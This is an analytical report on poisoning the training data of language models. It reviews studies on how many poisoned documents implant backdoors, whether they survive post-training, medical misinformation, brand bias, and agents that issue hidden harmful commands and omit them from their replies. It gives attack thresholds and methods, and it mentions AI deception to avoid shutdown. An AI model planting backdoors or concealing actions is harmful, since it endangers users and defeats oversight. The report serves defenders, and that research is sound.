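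A University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao released Nightshade in January 2024 for artists who object to companies training image generators on their work. The tool changes a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but a model trained on enough of these pictures learns to connect their subject with something else. The team said it wanted to make training on unlicensed art more expensive, so that paying for a licence becomes the better option. Nightshade could achieve this without ever breaking a commercial model, if cleaning the data cost enough.

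The team showed the effect on models it had trained or adjusted itself. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, a program that makes treated images easier to clean by recognising them and removing much of the alteration. Neither result establishes what has happened inside commercial image generators.

### Motives, means and the argument over strategy

States have the most money and patience for data poisoning, so they can run websites for years without a visible return and recruit people. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues on legal and strategic grounds that the United States should secretly poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI. He thinks using a compromised engineer on the other side would be the most likely method to succeed,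 but also the most difficult and risky. The article reports no operation that has taken place. Conti also warns that the United States is vulnerable to the same attack because its military systems use open, commercial and foreign datasets.

Criminals want money, so a specific, repeatable error is worth more to them than a worse model. They would profit from a malware detector that passes one family of files, or from an assistant that recommends a fraudulent site. Some of these errors may arise without deliberate poisoning. *Scam2Prompt* found malicious domains in the output of four commercial models, but crawlers could have collected those domains by accident from scams aimed at people.

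Activists usually have little money and need recruits, so they publicise what they are doing, and developers hear about it when potential recruits do. Insiders need neither money nor recruits. They may be working for a foreign service or a competitor, or may hold a grudge, but their access matters more to a defender than their motive.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), an INSS memorandum that also counts manipulated search sources as poisoning, calls the practice "a major strategic vulnerability" and "no longer hypothetical". It bases this on four cases that vary in strength. Users did quickly change the behavior of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, but it reacted to them live, with no long pipeline in between. The Wikipedia and LAION case appears to be the work of Carlini and colleagues, who edited no articles and served no poisoned images. Another case is a research study on dosing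 the blood thinner warfarin. The last is Pravda, for which there is less evidence about what happened after its material was collected.

Both Hershkovitz and Conti argue that poisoning takes few resources for the attacker and many for the defender. Publishing certainly takes few, but results are less certain, as the unrecited Doppelgänger pages and the empty Glassbridge pages suggest. DFRLab concludes that success varies greatly and often depends on chance. Alyukov and colleagues add that exaggerating the threat can lower trust in the media and increase support for repressive policies, and that it flatters the propagandists.

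The sceptics' evidence doesn't address Hershkovitz's most serious worry, which is poisoning that lies dormant until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it. Asking a chatbot about Ukraine wouldn't reveal that kind of poisoning. But a clean model would pass the same audits, so the argument doesn't establish how many models are affected, or whether any are. Hershkovitz advises the people in charge of government AI systems to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan for working under that uncertainty. That is a reasonable planning assumption for systems where a single failure could be disastrous, but the four cases don't establish that it is true of the models now in use.

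## How much poisoned data it takes

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually let the attacker control a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in a 2024 experiment that put backdoors into language models of several sizes. If attackers do need a fixed percentage, large models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the tokens would need 12 million for the small model and 260 million for the large one.

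The earlier experiments couldn't show whether the effect of poisoning depended on the poisoned share of the training data or on the number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so doubling the share would also double the number. There was also reason to doubt that the share mattered, because larger models learn from fewer examples and might learn from the poisoned documents despite the extra clean text around them.

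Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They kept the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. Anand cited this joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes for the figure of 250 documents.

### The 250-document experiment

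The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They set the amount of training text by the Chinchilla rule and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

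The backdoor was designed to be harmless and make the model write gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Researchers can test for gibberish during pretraining, but they can test for a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals only after post-training has taught the model to refuse.

The team scored the attack using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Random text scores far higher. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably worse.

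The attack failed at all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four with 250, where perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the results for the four sizes largely overlapped throughout training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the amount that would be needed under the old assumption.

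| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the largest model's training text, there was roughly one poisoned document for every billion tokens.

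The word "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, because the results were not identical across model sizes. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison, contrary to the old assumption. The team tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere in that range.

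The toy spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters. Clean messages without the attacker's mark had no effect on the mark's weight, however many there were. Similarly, if a trigger never occurs in clean text, adding more clean text should do little to make a language model unlearn it.

Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of weight updates involving poisoned samples also matters. A training program adjusts the model's weights once per batch, a group of items processed together. When the team put many poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, presumably because the same number of poisoned samples then affected fewer updates.

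### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the team repeated the test with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout the training run. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poison rate.

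They also poisoned checkpoints from early, midway and late in Pythia's original training. All three learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, even though the late one had been trained on four times as much clean text as the early one. Four batches hold about 4,000 samples, far more than 250, so a count that is enough in one set-up may not be enough in another.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In a second test, they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples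 to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The team fitted an equation to the GPT-3.5 results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned samples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n) raised to the power 0.9^β

As β grows, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned samples needed for a given success rate grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five poisoned samples, or perhaps ten, depending on how 0.9 was rounded. According to the paper, other equations would fit the same points, so this one is best read as a description of the range tested.

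Training settings had a bigger effect than dataset size. The number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on how far each update moved the weights, with larger updates requiring fewer samples.

A separate group has since checked the result on a more complicated behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent with 4 billion parameters so that, under a certain condition, it would add a hidden harmful command to the ones its user needed. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

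This supports count over share, though less strongly than the work of Souly and colleagues does, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. It also shows how much the threshold depends on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Stage | Not enough | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Fewer than about 50 samples | 50 to 90 samples |
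| Hidden command by an agent (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually, from about 1,000 |

Near the threshold, whether an attack works depends largely on chance. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues did four runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs finished with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer therefore can't tell from the training loss whether an attack worked, and one failed attack in a laboratory doesn't prove that the same amount of poison is safe.

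The share of poisoned data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor showed its behavior on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who supplies most of a small dataset is therefore more likely to produce a model that noticeably misbehaves on ordinary requests.

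Harder behaviours may also need much more poison in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a planted command. They got only a very weak effect from 2,500 poisoned documents, but a far stronger one when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned.

### What clean training undoes

A backdoor can fade with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In a related test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the one before. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned data brought the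 attack success rate close to zero.

Training aimed directly at the bad behaviour worked much faster. The team wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. Training on about 100 of these examples cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and longer training cut the Pythia backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

That result is encouraging for behaviours that post-training already covers, such as answering harmful requests, but less so for behaviours no developer has thought of, because the team knew exactly what to correct.

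### Limits, and the case for publishing

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors, and the largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial models. They also didn't put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code and bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish. The work on agents has begun to address this, but nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of a leading model.

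The figure of 250 also covers only poisoned documents that reach the dataset, because every experiment started with the poison already in it. An outsider has to get that many through crawling, text extraction and filtering, and Graf and colleagues' estimate for comment sections shows how much can be lost on the way.

The researchers considered the risk that publishing this result could encourage attackers. They note that their attacks were already in the literature and that they released no code or data. Their main argument is that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Defenders also need to know about attacks they had thought impossible. Anthropic thinks attackers gain less from the result, because their main difficulty was always getting material into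 a training set at all, rather than the exact number of documents.

The argument about who moves first is weaker than it sounds. It applies to a developer who holds the data, but a company that downloads a finished model can usually inspect only the model. Even for the developer, one document in a billion tokens is hard to find. The argument about surprise is stronger. A developer who judged risk by percentages would have dismissed a contamination of 0.00016% as noise, and after this study doing so is no longer reasonable.

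### When the share matters

A backdoor can avoid competing with clean text because its trigger is rare. But if an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, or make it favour one side of a well-known subject, the poisoned text competes with clean text on the same material, and more clean text dilutes its effect.

General degradation is the simplest case to put into mathematics. Let P stand for the clean text, Q for the poisoned text and ε for the poison rate. The model then learns from the mixture

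(1 − ε)P + εQ

and the training program looks for weights that minimise (1 − ε) times the loss on P plus ε times the loss on Q.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ. Its loss on clean text is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and its loss on poisoned text is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. If a fraction ε of the training text is poisoned, the overall loss is (1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = ε. Poisoning 1% of the text therefore moves the weight from 0 to 0.01 and raises the loss on clean text from 0 to 0.01², or 0.0001. Poisoning 2% moves the weight twice as far and raises the clean loss four times as much. Small amounts of poison do very little harm in this example because the clean loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small change in the weight barely raises the loss.

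*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that the same rule holds for models with any number of weights. The damage from a small poison rate ε is generally proportional to ε², as long as the loss is smooth and training has reached a well-defined minimum on clean text.

Real language models didn't follow that rule. Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters in pairs, one clean and one poisoned but otherwise alike, and counted the poison rate in tokens. They then measured how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, came close to a power law:

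Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a, which was not a whole number, started near 1 early in training, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means that damage shrinks faster as the poison rate falls, so whether larger models are more fragile depends on the rate.

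The exponent a matters when a developer measures damage at a high poison rate and extrapolates to a low one. If the rate falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the damage shrinks 10,000-fold with a = 2, 1,000-fold with a = 1.5, and 100-fold with a = 1. A developer who assumed a = 2 would underestimate the harm at the low rate by a factor of 10 if a were actually 1.5, or by a factor of 100 if it were 1.

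Halder and colleagues trace the odd exponent to the fact that training stops before a model has learned everything. A model learns some features of its data quickly and others, including many rare ones, very slowly. As the training time T increases, the part of the clean lesson still unlearned shrinks in proportion to T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows in proportion to T^γ. At the training time where the two effects balance, the theory gives

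a = 2β/(β + γ)

which is below 2 whenever the poison's influence grows at all. If β is twice γ, for instance, a is 4/3.

The derivation is a hypothesis that relies on assumptions about how language models train. The exact results are for a much simpler linear model, in which the exponent also depends on how much data there is per parameter. In one simulated setting, damage grew in proportion to ε when data was ample and to the square root of ε when data was scarce. When a feature has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can overwhelm them, so even a low poison rate does serious harm to the features it hits.

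Halder and colleagues used much the same kind of poison as Souly and colleagues, gibberish or a change of language after a trigger. But Souly and colleagues measured whether the trigger worked, which depended on the number of poisoned documents, while Halder and colleagues measured how well the model handled clean text, which depended on the poisoned share of the training data. The same documents can have both effects, but a few hundred are too small a share to lower quality noticeably, and a backdoored Pythia model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do, and they caution that their law may not extend to very low rates.

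Bias without a trigger also seems to depend on the share of poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. Graf and colleagues studied planted comments that favoured one company or product over another, and found that a given share had roughly the same effect across model sizes. In their smallest model, straight after pretraining, the preference for the favoured name was 55.3% without poison. It rose to 58.3% when poison made up just 0.001% of tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The effect grew more slowly than the share, since a hundred times as much poison produced only about six times the shift.

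### What a defender should estimate

For a narrow backdoor, the relevant estimate is the number of poisoned items one outsider could get into the final dataset. This equals the number they could place in a source multiplied by the fraction that would survive collection and filtering. If someone could place 10,000 documents, a filter would have to catch 97.5% of them to leave 250, and 99% to leave 100. Adding clean text to the dataset doesn't lower these counts.

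No single threshold is safe. Poisoning failed with 100 documents in pretraining but worked with 50 to 90 samples in fine-tuning, so developers need a separate estimate for each stage. In fine-tuning, one annotator or one busy account could plausibly supply that many, so a cap on each contributor is more useful than a cap on the overall poison rate.

The risk of broad effects is best estimated from the share of training tokens that are poisoned. The Pravda network's 40,000 pages in Common Crawl are 160 times the 250 documents found sufficient to plant a backdoor, but the network has no known trigger, so its share of the text on a particular story is more informative. None of these studies tested shares by topic, but if the effect of poison depends mainly on how much clean text covers the same subject, a total for the whole corpus won't show which topics are most vulnerable. For example, if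 a corpus has 200 documents about a small company and an outsider adds 50 of similar length, the outsider has written a fifth of the text about that company.

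## What poisoned pretraining data does to a finished model

Developers usually post-train a model before users get it, and an outsider who has poisoned web pages usually has no access to the post-training data. Whether the poison affects users therefore usually depends on whether its effects survive clean post-training, meaning post-training on unpoisoned data.

Post-training can include instruction tuning on example conversations, preference training on ratings of competing answers, and reinforcement learning on rewarded tasks. Many studies of poisoned pretraining, including those by Souly and colleagues and by Halder and colleagues, don't include a realistic version of these stages.

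### Which effects survived in 2024

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through later training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They planted four effects, each in a separate set of models, then put every model through clean instruction tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. They counted an effect as persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

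| Planted effect | Needs a trigger | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or one false fact, over the alternative | No | Persisted |

The effect that disappeared was the one post-training addressed most directly. The safety examples taught the models how to respond to harmful requests, but presumably nothing in the data taught them how to handle a trigger for gibberish. When a harmful request included the trigger for the effect that disappeared, the models still often produced incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, and that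 a more capable model might learn it.

Earlier in 2024, in the "sleeper agents" study, Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training failed to remove backdoors. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, the results show that a backdoor that resists safety training in one set-up may not resist it in another.

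The gibberish attack clearly persisted even when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion. Zhang and colleagues tested low rates only for this attack, their most potent, so the figure doesn't apply to the others. Without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote as fluently as clean ones.

### Medical misinformation

A poisoned model can repeat false claims without a trigger, and false medical claims can injure people. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* using the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have trained models on. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. They then replaced some genuine text with machine-written misinformation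 and trained models on the altered copies.

When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret alone because clean models also make medical mistakes. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a more useful comparison from the study, which found that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation (about 2,000 articles) led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

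The poisoned share looks larger when measured within a single topic. If the 60 topics were equally common and didn't overlap, each would account for about 0.075% of the documents. Poison that made up 0.001% of the whole dataset and was all on one topic would then be roughly 1.3% of the material on that topic. This estimate is rough because it mixes documents with tokens.

When the team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text in one of the three fields, the models also produced more harmful content on other medical subjects. Neither instruction tuning nor rewording the prompts repaired the poisoned models.

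Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem either, because the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a model can do well on it and still give dangerous advice on topics the questions don't cover.

The team altered a dataset and trained its own models on it, although NYU Langone, the medical centre that publicised the work, describes the team as having injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The team estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and that generating them would cost under $100. That is twenty times as many articles as the team used in its own experiment, for twenty times as much text, so the estimate assumes that an attack's success depends on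 the share of poisoned text. This assumption is reasonable for a false belief that competes with accurate text, but the team didn't test it at that scale.

The team's remedy checks the poisoned model's answers without changing the model. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in near real time. It works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

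If 7 in every 100 answers were harmful, a check with that recall would miss about one harmful answer in every 175 answers it checked. Its usefulness also depends on its false positive rate. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless answers, a reviewer would see about nine false alarms for every six real ones. The method also works only for subjects with a reliable, maintained database of facts, so it couldn't detect whether a model had learned to favour one car maker over another.

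### A preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set, and also trained models to find out what such comments would do. The comments favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned each on the same clean safety and chat examples.

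They measured the preference by comparing pairs of answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model's score was how often it gave the higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's company, so a neutral model would score about 50%. The table shows how far models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned scored above clean models of the same size.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share retained |
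|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining gave all five models about the same bias, but the larger ones lost more of it in tuning. The remaining bias doesn't decline perfectly steadily with size, and the shifts in the two largest models are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference between them. After tuning, even the clean models' scores ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% depending on size.

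Instruction tuning also nearly erased the difference between light and heavy poisoning. In the largest model, it cut the shift from 11.2 to 2.3 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, from 18.7 to 3.3 points at 0.01%, and from 19.0 to 2.6 points at 0.1%. The team tested three layouts for the planted comments. Larger models retained less of the bias with all three, and with one layout the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept no measurable bias.

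This is the most reassuring result so far, but Graf and colleagues measured probabilities and didn't check whether the models would recommend the favoured company when writing their own answers. They also used only one stage of post-training, on models far smaller than commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues had planted the same kind of preference in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it survived both instruction tuning and preference training.

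### An unsafe action that grew stronger

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a much less reassuring result for agents. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The planted behaviour was writing an unsafe command that would have let an attacker run programs on the user's machine.

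The team gave each agent about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger and let it try every prompt 32 times. They repeated the whole training process three times for each size with different random seeds. These are the results for the strongest of their four conditions, after all the clean post-training:

| Parameters | Prompts with the unsafe action at least once in 32 tries | Range across the three runs | Share of single tries |
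|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

Counting a prompt if the action appears even once in 32 tries makes rare behaviour look common. If each try has an independent chance p of producing the action, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)³²

When p is 1%, this measure is already 28%. Hu and colleagues chose it because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. It is sensible for judging the danger to a large user base, but the single-try rate better describes the risk to one user on one occasion.

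Comparing the two columns also shows that the successes were unevenly spread. If all prompts and training runs had been equally vulnerable, the 1.7-billion-parameter agents, with a single-try rate of 10.9%, would have taken the action at least once on more than 97% of prompts. They did so on only 51.9%, so some combinations of prompt and training run triggered the behaviour often and others hardly ever. A tester who tries a handful of prompts on one model could easily miss the behaviour.

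Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest models, the 32-try rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning alone made five passes over more than 140,000 clean examples. By comparison, 100,000 clean examples nearly erased the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama by fine-tuning.

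Before any post-training, the same large models averaged only 30.2%, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format the agent will use. The backdoor appears once instruction tuning teaches the model that format. A developer who tests only the pretrained checkpoint could therefore approve a model that proves dangerous when used as an agent.

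Capability scores did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, the poisoned agents matched the correct command exactly in 11.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned agents produced the unsafe command in at most 0.06% of tries, and the clean agents never produced it.

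With 4 billion parameters, the 32-try rates in the other three conditions were much lower, at 10.5%, 3.2% and 0.0%, so the 92.7% is closer to a worst case than to a typical outcome. The strongest condition also required roughly half a million poisoned documents (0.1% of 100 billion tokens), over ten times the number of Pravda pages found in Common Crawl. When the team used 250 documents, which had been enough to produce gibberish, the unsafe action never appeared at any of the three model sizes, though they ran each of those tests only once.

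### When post-training strengthens or reverses an effect

Clean post-training doesn't simply reduce the effects of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour. Its set-up is similar to data poisoning, though that isn't its subject. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the pretraining text. One model's added documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and another's showed them behaving well. The team then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where an AI could deceive its developers to avoid being shut down.

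Before post-training, a model with no added documents chose the unsafe action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. The rate was 51% for the model with added stories of bad behaviour and 9% for the one with added stories of good behaviour. All the models then received identical instruction tuning and preference training. Afterwards, when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with added stories of good behaviour chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents.

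After post-training, the effect of the bad examples reversed, and the model trained on them chose the unsafe action less often than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not establish, that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Other experiments did produce a lasting increase in unsafe choices. A test on a pretrained checkpoint can therefore mispredict even the direction of an effect in the finished model.

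In experiments that plant a behaviour after pretraining, further training has also had mixed effects. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning could erase a planted behaviour and leave the model's capabilities intact. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor.

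### Why the trends with size differ

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted effect, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models showed more of it. The experiments differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the disagreement to one cause yet.

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
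| Planted effect | A general preference, without a trigger | An unsafe action, with a trigger |
| Pretraining text | 2.6 to 52 billion tokens, growing with the model | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.1% | 2.6 to 52 million | 100 million at every size |
| Clean post-training | Instruction tuning | Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
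| Measure | How often the model finds the favoured answer more probable | Whether the action appears at least once in 32 tries |

The most plausible explanation is the kind of behaviour involved, though this is conjecture. A general preference affects ordinary answers, so training on clean conversations can counteract it even if they never mention the companies. Larger models may pick up the even-handed style of those conversations more completely. A behaviour tied to a trigger isn't corrected this way if the trigger never appears in the clean data. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but they didn't test this separately.

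The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. Counting any success in 32 tries raises the percentages, but the single-try rates in Hu and colleagues' experiment also rose steeply with size. The two teams also use different starting points. Graf and colleagues' retention figure compares a model before and after tuning, which would make little sense for the agents because most of their backdoor became visible only after tuning.

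Differences in the amount of poison make the disagreement harder to explain. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text at the same poison rate. Their largest model was therefore trained on twenty times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest, yet it retained a smaller share of the effect. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of poison at every model size, and their largest model showed the strongest effect despite having the least poison per parameter.

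Because all the models trained on the same amount of text, the smallest read about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, so size varied together with how thoroughly each model had trained. A few extra runs in one of the weaker conditions suggest that this could matter. In those runs, the team matched the amount of text to each model's size and always used 50,000 poisoned documents. The 32-try rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The share of poison also differed between these runs, and the team ran each only once, though results vary a lot with the random seed. Still, the results don't fit a simple rule that bigger models are more vulnerable.

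Zhang and colleagues' older experiment is a partial check on the two newer trends, because it used the same amount of text for models of every size and tested both a preference and several backdoors. Only the tendency to leak confidential prompts clearly worsened in larger models. The team found no relationship between model size and the other effects, which suggests that neither trend is general.

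Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but acknowledge that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. They tested three sizes of model, the largest with 4 billion parameters, which is a weak basis for predicting how models many times bigger would behave. Still, their results are a good reason not to rely on size or ordinary post-training for protection, especially in agents that can run commands.

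A developer with a large model could get more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers add harmless backdoors to their own pretraining data, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain after the full training process. Because the developer would know every trigger, it could measure persistence at the scale of the model it intends to release.

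## Checking post-training data and downloaded models

A post-training dataset might hold ten thousand examples, while a pretraining corpus holds billions of pages. The main reason to review the smaller set separately is that one contractor or one busy account could supply enough poisoned examples to affect the model. Developers also often train on a post-training set several times, and little clean training follows that might weaken the effect of the poisoned examples. The usual argument, that each example has more influence in a small set, is only partly right, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples matters more in fine-tuning than their share.

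Developers commission post-training data from contractors, collect it from users, download it from public repositories or generate it with other models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that most of it is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider (user ratings are the main exception). But an insider can study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them, whereas someone who poisons web pages can't control what survives. They also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because companies expect attacks to come from the internet. They offer no measurements, but a developer can easily check this by listing the filters applied to each of its datasets.

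### Worked examples

A worked example pairs a request with the answer the model should imitate. In 2023 Wan and colleagues showed that a small number of poisoned examples in post-training could make a model produce malicious output whenever a trigger appeared. Newer experiments have used poisoned data to make models take chosen actions as well as produce chosen text.

The hidden command that Pallakonda and colleagues planted in AI agents is a good test of what a reviewer would notice. Agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters issued the command in response to at least 99.6% of triggered requests and no more than 0.6% of ordinary ones. At standard settings, their replies never mentioned it. When the team showed the original, unpoisoned model the same command and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned the command. The poisoned agents had learned to leave it out because the replies in the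 poisoned examples did, without any instruction to conceal anything.

A reviewer who reads only the replies in such a dataset will therefore find nothing wrong. For agent data, reviewers have to compare every recorded action with what the user asked for.

### Preference ratings

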